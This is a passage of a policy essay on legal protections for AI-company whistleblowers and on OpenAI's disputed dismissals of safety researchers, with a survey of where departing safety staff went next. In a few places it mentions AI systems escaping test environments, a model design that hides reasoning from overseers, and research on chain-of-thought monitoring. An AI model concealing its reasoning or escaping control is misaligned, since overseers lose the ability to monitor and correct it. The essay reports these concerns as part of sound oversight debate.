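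An engineer who qualified could safely report to a manager, a safety colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform directors every quarter.

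If the company fired the engineer anyway, the engineer would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. According to the text on FindLaw, the company would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This matters because an employer can nearly always give another reason, as OpenAI did when it fired a safety executive in January 2026. A judge deciding whether to issue a temporary order while the case continues must consider the chilling effect on other employees. A plaintiff who wins can recover legal fees.

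The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The prospect of a lawsuit and bad publicity is a much better deterrent than the fine.

California's general whistleblower law may offer a more useful route. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Breaking these rules violates California law, so the general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it, whatever their job. If the published framework required a safety test before each new run and the company skipped it, the engineer could report the missing test without having to estimate the chance of catastrophe. But this route only works if the company has broken a promise it made,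 and the engineer's company may have followed its framework fully.

Even if the engineer makes a protected report and keeps the job, the training run might still go ahead. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law.

### The proposed federal law

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their role. The bill would protect reports of two kinds of "AI violation": a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model.

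This is much closer to what the engineer needs, because it has no threshold of 50 deaths and no list of ways in which a model must cause harm. The engineer could go to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a manager. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first.

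Gitau and colleagues support the bill but think the words "appropriately respond" could leave people like the engineer unprotected. The engineer would have to prove both the danger and that the company had handled it badly. The company could argue that the meeting where managers considered the objection, or a memo explaining why they disagreed, was an appropriate response. No comparable federal law contains this requirement, and courts could take years to settle what it means. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the words.

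They also point out that the bill doesn't mention equity. American courts have disagreed about whether, and how, to compensate people for unvested equity. If a court counted only cash as back pay, double back pay for an engineer at the Anthropic median would come to between 86% and 112% of total yearly pay. When half of someone's pay is equity, doubling the cash replaces their lost pay but adds no penalty for the employer. A court might award more as damages, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't count on it.

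Many foreign employees hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so losing the job could also mean having to leave the country. The bill gives no specific protection against that. It offers little protection to researchers at outside organisations that test a company's models under a partnership, since they are not the company's employees or contractors.

In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no action since the bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats the defence bill as essential, so the amendment gives the protections their best chance of a vote.

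A rival proposal could leave the engineer worse off. Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. They had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper analyzed it in *US Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection for employees who report "a violation of federal AI law" but does not mention dangers that break no law. The draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development for three years. If courts decided that this included SB 53's whistleblower provisions, a safety researcher in California would lose the right to report a lawful danger, with no equivalent to replace it.

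The law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI legislation listed only one enacted law on 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent (Steptoe, 2026). In mid-September senators were still negotiating a wider bill that would make AI companies show they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

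### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Like California's general law, the Directive protects reports of lawbreaking, not reports of danger alone. But the AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless training run that is lawful in the United States could be a breach in the EU. The case for a breach would be weaker if the company never intended to release the model there.

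The Directive is broader than the American laws in some other ways. It covers contractors, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the protection of relatives relevant to the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The largest difference concerns the press. The Directive can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar provision to the federal bill, with an exception for classified information. They acknowledge that protecting employees who go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

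The EU AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models. It has a reporting channel that Gitau and colleagues describe as the first in the world to specialise in AI. An engineer in San Francisco could perhaps use it to alert European officials, but if the company then fired the engineer, American law would almost certainly decide the case. The Directive is more useful to someone who works in a frontier company's Paris or Dublin office.

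### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what employees disclose, and their critics accept several of them. The "Right to Warn" signatories agreed that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. A training method that took years to develop can lose much of its commercial value once a competitor learns of it. An employee who leaves for that competitor could disclose the method and call it a safety warning.

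Secrecy can also protect the public. A detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen or broke out of a test environment might help somebody repeat it. Stolen models are dangerous for similar reasons, which is why the federal bill treats poor security as something worth reporting. The Great American AI Act would let companies redact their published safety reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

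Legal exposure is another reason. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If an engineer publicly contradicts the company's risk report, regulators and shareholders' lawyers may treat the contradiction as evidence, even if the engineer has seen only one part of the system and is mistaken about the rest.

These arguments support confidentiality agreements much more than non-disparagement clauses. A former employee can call the company reckless without revealing a training method or making a model easier to steal. The better defence of non-disparagement clauses is that people can freely agree to them in exchange for severance pay, and that mutual clauses also protect the employee's reputation. That defence doesn't work for OpenAI's 2024 agreement, which offered people only equity they had already earned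 and forbade them to mention the agreement.

The hardest cases are warnings that need confidential evidence to be convincing. The engineer reveals no secret by saying publicly that AI might kill everyone, but readers have heard that before. A test result showing that this particular model tries to escape would be far more persuasive, but publishing it would probably break the confidentiality agreement. The "Right to Warn" signatories and Gitau and colleagues both propose that employees normally try other channels first and go public if those fail. A company can reasonably object that this leaves one employee to judge when the other channels have failed. Without such a rule, however, the company decides whether the public sees the result, and it may have billions of dollars at stake in the training run.

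## Have AI companies dismissed people for warning?

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have fired someone simply for saying in public that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But OpenAI has fired at least five researchers, most of them from its safety teams, after accusing them of leaking or mishandling information. Four of the five dispute the accusation, and some believe they were fired for pressing the company on safety.

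Outsiders rarely learn why a company really fired somebody, but they can ask five questions about each case:

- What did the person say, and to whom? Posting an opinion online is very different from sending a design document to a competitor.
- What reason did the employer give? Outsiders may be able to check a specific accusation, whereas a phrase such as "loss of trust" is almost impossible to disprove.
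- How soon after the warning did the dismissal come?
- How did the employer treat comparable colleagues, both those who broke the same rule without warning of anything and those who gave the same warning without breaking a rule?
- Which documents are public, and who wrote them?

A dismissal soon after a warning is weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee is a safety researcher, because raising concerns is part of the job. If a researcher raises a serious concern about once a month, at random times, there is a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) that they raised at least one in the month before any given date. Most dismissals of such researchers would therefore come within a month of a warning even if the warnings had no effect on the employer's decision.

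### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control superintelligence. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI had accused both men of leaking confidential information and that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November.

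Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast in June 2024, and the blogger thezvi went through it in detail in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said this angered the company's leaders and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

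The alleged leak involved another document, a set of ideas about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner had shared it with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already announced that it wanted to work out how to control superintelligence within four years, which implies a similar date.

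Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Months passed between either document and Aschenbrenner's dismissal, so the timing does little to show why OpenAI fired him. OpenAI also fired his colleague Izmailov over alleged leaks, and Izmailov isn't known to have written a security memo, which gives some support to the company's explanation. But both dismissals could also have been about loyalty. Aschenbrenner had not signed the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed.

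Neither the memo nor any written reason for the dismissal is public, so nearly all the detail comes from the man OpenAI fired. Some former colleagues share his view that the security concerns were part of the reason. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for warning its board about theft. That is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who told a newspaper that AI might kill everyone.

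### Helen Toner and Sam Altman

Helen Toner was a member of OpenAI's board and a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In October 2023 the centre published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* discussed how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, for example by making a sacrifice that an insincere company would avoid. It praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude chatbot, and said this had avoided adding to the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have provoked.

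According to the New York Times, Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper. He wrote that it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the company, and that criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

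Toner lost her board seat, but probably not mainly because of the paper. On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors fired Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Toner left the board as part of the settlement. So did Tasha McCauley, who had no part in the paper, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to fire Altman, stayed. Fortune (2024) describes the departing directors as the ones who focused on AGI safety, and reports that Kokotajlo saw their removal as a turning point.

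The case shows that a chief executive who had signed a statement about extinction a few months earlier could still try to remove a director over a few critical paragraphs. But the paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with a competitor during a government investigation, and never said that AI might end humanity. Altman had a reasonable argument that directors should raise such criticism inside the company first. The argument against him is that OpenAI's board was supposed to answer to a charitable mission, not to shareholders, and that an outside expert who can't publish an unflattering comparison is less useful as a supervisor.

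### The three dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the firings the same day. The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. OpenAI publicly defended its decision on 9 October, which is why some people date the firings to that day.

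All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager. They had also campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible to people.

This last subject had become commercially sensitive. Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a person or another program can read it and may notice that the model is planning to cheat or escape. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper with Korbak and Balesni as lead authors, argued that this ability to read a model's reasoning is useful but could easily be lost. Its other authors included Wang, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief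 research officer. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that a new OpenAI model, Astra, used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see.

OpenAI treated that article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal, summarising the Wall Street Journal's investigation, reports that the security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI found that they had set messages in their chats with him to delete automatically after a set time.

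#### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October it wrote that it had parted ways with them "after a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

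Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI gave Fortune slightly more detail, saying it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations of its information policies. OpenAI did not say what the violations were, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has real reasons to worry about leaks. A few weeks earlier, police had arrested a Saudi engineer at the company for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Security teams can't recover auto-deleted messages. Employers also often avoid publishing details of misconduct, partly because the people they name might sue.

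#### The researchers' account

The letter went to the various groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, the three deny that they gave The Information its story about Astra, and they deny any wrongdoing in their contacts with METR. They also say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Each has given a separate explanation of the dismissal:

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, as the researcher tells it | The researcher's answer |
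|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The work required contact with other companies, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material |

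Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the reason in a meeting and never put it in writing. He says a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

None of these researchers is known to have publicly warned about OpenAI before the company fired them. They describe something closer to punishment for arguing inside the company and for working with outsiders. News coverage sometimes simplifies this. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about the dangers of AI.

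#### Which account is more convincing?

OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling sensitive information, and they reply that they never shared confidential information. Both statements could be true. Someone who discussed work on a personal phone with disappearing messages might have broken a rule about handling information even if no confidential information left the company. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR, but the objection may have been to the app he used and not to what he told METR.

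Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak, because people who care about security, as safety researchers tend to, often use them routinely. But the researchers also can't use the deleted messages to prove their innocence.

The differing explanations count somewhat against OpenAI. If the company had discovered three people passing model designs to the same outsider, it would presumably have told all three the same thing. Instead, one says the explanation he was given involved METR, and another says it involved an executive's email account. OpenAI may have found several unrelated violations, as it told Fortune. Or it may have searched the researchers' records for any violation it could find. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing whether the security team searched other people's phones and email as thoroughly.

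OpenAI's complaint about contact with outsiders is also a little awkward. When it answered questions from Congress on 31 August, it cited assessments by METR and Redwood Research, according to a follow-up letter by Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas. A month later it fired METR's main technical contact and two of his colleagues after an investigation into their chats with a Redwood researcher. The accusation could still be true, because a company can invite an auditor in and still forbid its staff to discuss other projects with that auditor.

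On the public evidence, it seems likely that OpenAI sincerely suspected a leak but has not shown that the three were responsible for one. It is unclear whether their safety campaigning made the company quicker to suspect them or led it to treat them more harshly afterwards.

#### The claimed chilling effect

The three wrote that the dismissals, and how OpenAI talked about them, were making current employees "afraid to speak". Wang concluded that any remaining colleague who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why." The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access.

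The three fired employees' evidence is mostly what colleagues told them, and having just been fired, they are not neutral judges of the company's morale. Forlini found that OpenAI's staff were still arguing about the dismissals, so the company had not silenced everyone. A chilling effect is still plausible, because OpenAI has not said what the three did or where the limit lies, and a cautious employee might avoid outside researchers altogether. The unlocked phones may matter as much as the dismissals, because even an employee with nothing to hide may not want a security team reading private messages.

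Kokotajlo had made a similar complaint in 2024, when he told Fortune that there was a chilling effect on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what they could publish.

#### What happened next

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of researchers they called "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

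The letter also describes two other OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. How OpenAI later treated those two employees would be useful evidence, because their warning turned out to be right and nobody seems to have accused them of a leak.

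None of the three researchers appears to have sued. A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce its investigation file, which would do more to settle the dispute than further statements from either side.

### Another disputed dismissal at OpenAI

Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive. Beiermeister had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, but OpenAI said the reason for the firing was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

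The disagreement was about an ordinary product, not extinction. It is relevant because, as in the other cases, an employee objected to something the company wanted to do, and the company dismissed the employee over alleged misconduct without publishing evidence. Several such disputes at one company are more suspicious than one. But OpenAI employs thousands of people, many of whom disagree with some decision, and a few will commit misconduct. Reporters also have more reason to write about a fired safety executive than a fired accountant.

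### People who warned and kept their jobs

Many more employees have warned publicly without losing their jobs. The clearest examples are Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon's resignation post. Hubinger's remark that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence was more damaging than anything Korbak, Wang or Balesni had said in public before OpenAI fired them. He made it shortly before Anthropic's share sale, when executives might have been especially keen to keep him quiet.

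There are no public reports that Anthropic dismissed or disciplined any of the three. That is reassuring, but only a few months have passed, and outsiders would probably not hear about a missed promotion or a less interesting assignment. Neel Nanda's case covers a longer period, since he is still at Google DeepMind more than two years after signing the "Right to Warn" letter by name.

The largest group is the hundreds of people, some of them at OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If OpenAI had fired even a few of them for signing, the news would probably have become public. But OpenAI itself quickly endorsed the letter, so its employees took little risk.

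Other companies may be less tolerant than Anthropic, whose chief executive has voiced fears similar to Hubinger's and which recruits people who worry about AI. Firing Hubinger for voicing that worry would have embarrassed the company and perhaps led other safety researchers to resign. A less prominent employee at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger would have much less protection, and there is hardly any public evidence about such people.

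AI companies seem to mind what employees reveal much more than how alarming they sound. Employees who publicly warned that AI might kill everyone kept their jobs, while those who were dismissed had allegedly told too much to a few experts. Aschenbrenner sent a document to three people, and the accusations of 2026 centre on chats with one outside researcher and dealings with one auditor. However, the best examples of tolerance come from Anthropic and all the dismissals come from OpenAI, so the pattern may partly reflect a difference between the two companies.

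### Was the punishment for the warning or for the disclosure?

An employee who warns of danger may also have broken a confidentiality rule. The company can then truthfully say it fired the person for the disclosure, even if it would have forgiven the same disclosure from someone else.

Suppose that a company fires 20 out of every 100 employees who break its confidentiality rules for ordinary reasons, such as boasting to a friend about a new model. It fires 60 out of every 100 who commit equally serious breaches while warning of danger. The stated reason is accurate in all 60 cases. But 20 of those people would have lost their jobs anyway, so the warning made the difference for the other 40:

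*share of dismissals due to the warning = (60 − 20) ÷ 60 = two thirds*

The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why proof of a leak wouldn't settle the argument about OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's central claim is that OpenAI would have reprimanded him rather than dismissed him if not for the memo, and that could be true even if he leaked.

Estimating the real figures would require OpenAI's disciplinary records. The most useful comparison would be with employees who discussed unreleased models with friends, recruiters or investors but had no criticism to make. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if it usually fired those employees too, while the researchers' suspicions would be more convincing if it usually gave them a warning.

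It would also help to know whom OpenAI investigated over the Astra article. A security team looking for a leaker would normally start with everyone who knew the secret and continue until it found the source or ran out of leads. If the team looked only at people who had criticised the design, it was investigating critics rather than trying to find the leaker. Other useful evidence would be whether OpenAI had a written rule against disappearing messages before September 2026, and whether executives followed it. The company's willingness to discuss the danger afterwards also matters, because a company that fires people for a leak should still be willing to discuss the danger they raised.

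Sometimes no evidence could show whether a company dismissed someone for warning the public or for revealing a secret, because the danger they warned about is itself the secret. If Astra's design does hide its reasoning from people, that design is both a trade secret and the reason to worry.

Independent auditors are supposed to solve this problem. An organisation such as METR can review confidential material, promise to protect it, and tell the public whether there is cause for alarm. The dispute over Korbak therefore matters to other OpenAI employees too. If he simply used the wrong app, OpenAI could tell its staff which one to use. But if OpenAI fired him for being too frank with the auditor, its employees have lost one of the few ways to raise the alarm without revealing secrets to the public.

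## Where did those who left work afterwards?

The best-known people who warned of catastrophe as they resigned have mostly done well. One joined a rival company, two started businesses and another runs a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. There is no public evidence that employers have blacklisted any of them. But several were so well regarded that they would have found work anyway, and less famous leavers are harder to trace.

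### Who left and what they did next

The table covers people who left a frontier AI company between 2023 and 2026 and either gave catastrophic risk from AI as a reason or publicly warned of it within a year. "Planned" means the person announced the intention when they left. "No later post confirmed" does not mean the person is out of work.

| Name | Former post | Departure and warning | What came next |
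|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Senior researcher, Google | Resigned in May 2023; press interviews | Spoke publicly about AI risk; shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 |
| William Saunders | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Resigned in February 2024; signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June | Testified to a US Senate subcommittee; no later post confirmed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Resigned in April 2024; online comments, then the "Right to Warn" letter | Leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit |
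| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Fired in April 2024; published a long essay in June | Founded and runs a hedge fund |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Resigned in May 2024; no warning at the time | Founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Resigned in May 2024; posts on X | Joined Anthropic, where he co-leads a safety team |
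| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | Resigned in October 2024; online essay | Planned to start or join a policy non-profit |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Resigned in November 2024; farewell message | Independent researcher and author |
| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher, OpenAI | Resigned in late 2024; farewell message | Planned a break; no later post confirmed |
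| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Left in November 2024; posts on X in January 2025 | No later post confirmed |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards researcher, Anthropic | Resigned in February 2026; open letter | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | Resigned in September 2026; post on X | No later post confirmed |

Some of these people fit the rule better than others. Adler described himself as "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and wondered whether humanity would still exist by the time he retired. Ngo wrote that helping to prevent existential risk while at OpenAI had proved much harder than expected. Brundage barely qualifies, because his warning that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI was more about preparation than extinction. Sutskever doesn't strictly qualify, but most accounts of safety-minded departures include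 him.

The rule leaves out people who moved for similar reasons but did not warn the public. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left in 2024 to concentrate on safe AI and joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024), but he did not publicly warn of catastrophe. Pavel Izmailov and Cullen O'Keefe also left OpenAI that spring, and neither is known for such a warning. The rule also excludes the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, because their public letter was mainly about how the company had treated them.

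Counted by what they did next, the 12 people divide as follows.

| Next step | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AI company | 1 | Leike |
| New company or fund | 2 | Aschenbrenner, Sutskever |
| Non-profit or university | 2 | Kokotajlo, Brundage (planned) |
| Government | 0 | |
| Independent speaking, research or writing | 2 | Hinton, Ngo |
| Out of the field | 1 | Sharma (planned) |
| Not confirmed | 4 | Saunders, Campbell, Adler, Coxon |

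Only six of the 12 have a confirmed next step, which is far too few to estimate a rate for the industry. If employers shut out 40% of all people who leave and warn of the risk, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.6⁶) that a random sample of six included nobody who had been shut out. So even a random sample of six with nobody shut out could barely rule out a rate of 40%, and these six are far from random.

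The zero for government is also less meaningful than it looks, because governments do hire people who have worked on the dangers of AI inside a frontier company. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. She isn't in the table because she isn't known for a public warning.

Campbell and Ngo are two of the less famous leavers. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* described Campbell's exit as the latest of several by people who often complained about changes in OpenAI's culture and too little investment in safety. In her farewell message, she urged colleagues to consider that their approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected within the decade. She wrote that she would rest first, then talk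 to many people about gaps in AI safety and policy before committing to a new role, which she doesn't seem to have expected any trouble finding.

Ngo had worked on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. In *Dreamers and Doomers*, Hsu introduces him as an independent researcher and philosopher whose first book, a collection of 22 science fiction stories about AI, came out in December 2025. This work probably pays much less, and less reliably, than a job at OpenAI. Any lost income counts as a cost of warning only if he wanted another job at an AI company, and his farewell message suggests that he didn't.

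### Hinton and Sutskever

Hinton did not need another employer when he left Google at 75. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton told the New York Times he used to think general AI was decades away but had since shortened his estimate. In October 2024, 17 months after his resignation, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

Hinton's Nobel Prize was for research on artificial neural networks that he and his co-winner had done decades earlier, not for his warning. But it shows that he kept his standing among leading scientists after more than a year of telling reporters that AI might wipe out humanity. It also helped him afterwards, because newspapers could introduce him as a Nobel laureate.

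Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret. He left OpenAI six months after helping to remove Altman, and Lichtenberg writes that he resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. Yet in his farewell statement, Sutskever called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He also wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Hetzner, 2024).

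That may have been his honest opinion. But he published it in May 2024, a few days before the press exposed OpenAI's exit agreement, which threatened departing employees' vested equity. Nobody has shown that the agreement affected what Sutskever wrote. Still, a polite farewell to OpenAI from that time is poor evidence that the person leaving wasn't worried.

In June 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which would put safety first as it developed AI that might outsmart people, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). By September it had raised $1 billion. This is an exceptionally good career outcome, but investors would probably have backed him whatever he said about risk, because he was already in high demand. Musk had once called hiring him for OpenAI one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had.

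### Leike: hired by a rival

Leike publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. By contrast, the whistleblowers in the American fraud lawsuits spent an average of more than a year between jobs.

His qualifications explain much of this. Before joining OpenAI, he worked at DeepMind, where he built an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. At OpenAI he worked on aligning ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he wrote much of the company's plan for controlling AI systems more capable than people. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which does similar work.

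The MATS biography also mentions that TIME named Leike one of the 100 most influential people in AI in both 2023 and 2024. The first list came out before he resigned, so the warning can't have made him famous, and a rival would have wanted to hire him even without it.

The warning may still have helped him at Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and have presented it as the more careful company. A senior OpenAI researcher who says publicly that OpenAI has put products ahead of safety supports Anthropic's argument for existing. An employer that disagreed with him about the danger might have seen the same posts as a sign that he would criticise it too.

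Leike's case is good evidence that one frontier company will hire a prominent researcher who has criticised another. It is weak evidence that Meta or xAI would have done so, or that any frontier company would hire someone who has criticised the whole industry. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of recklessness, so a move between those two is hard to imagine. He presumably wouldn't want one either, which makes blacklisting harder to detect. If someone who thinks every frontier company is reckless never works for one again, that could be the employers' choice or their own.

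### Aschenbrenner: from dismissal to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner was about 22 when OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak, and he had no known record as a professional investor. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he predicted that AI systems would be able to do AI research themselves by 2027. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could then squeeze a decade of progress into less than a year and produce superintelligence. He also described four risks to humanity and urged the United States to protect its AI secrets from countries such as China.

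Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund with the same name. His backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund invested in companies that would profit if AI advanced as quickly as he expected. It had about $1.5 billion in October 2025 and about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026.

Aschenbrenner's fund nearly collapsed the same month. It had borrowed heavily to increase its bets, and when AI investments fell, its lenders demanded more collateral, so it had to sell most of its shares in public companies to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, investors lost 65% after fees between July and September. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*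 that by early August the fund was already making a new $400 million bet.

Despite the crash, Aschenbrenner could tell investors in November that the fund was up 88.5% for the year through September, as reported in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Both figures can be correct because the fund had risen so much beforehand:

*value at the end of June = 1.885 ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 5.39 times the value on 1 January*

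An investment of $100 in the fund on 1 January would have been worth about $539 at the end of June and $188.50 at the end of September. The same amount invested at the end of June would have been worth $35 by then. Aschenbrenner summarised his new attitude to risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", where "existential risk" meant a risk to the fund's survival.

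Aschenbrenner's essay contained both a forecast and a warning, and investors probably cared much more about the forecast. Someone who believes that AI will soon do most intellectual work has a reason to buy shares in the companies that make its chips and run its data centres, whether or not they believe it might kill everyone. His career is therefore strong evidence that a famous essay about AI can attract money, but only weak evidence that warnings of extinction can.

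It does show that losing a job at a frontier company doesn't have to end a young researcher's career. OpenAI might have objected to an employee publishing that essay, since it had accused him of leaking a much shorter document about preparing for AGI. But few dismissed researchers could repeat what he did.

### Kokotajlo: a forecaster at a non-profit

Kokotajlo was a graduate student in philosophy before he joined OpenAI's governance staff in 2022. He wasn't a senior manager, and few people outside the field had heard of him when he resigned two years later. He became well known for refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and then helping to organise the "Right to Warn" letter.

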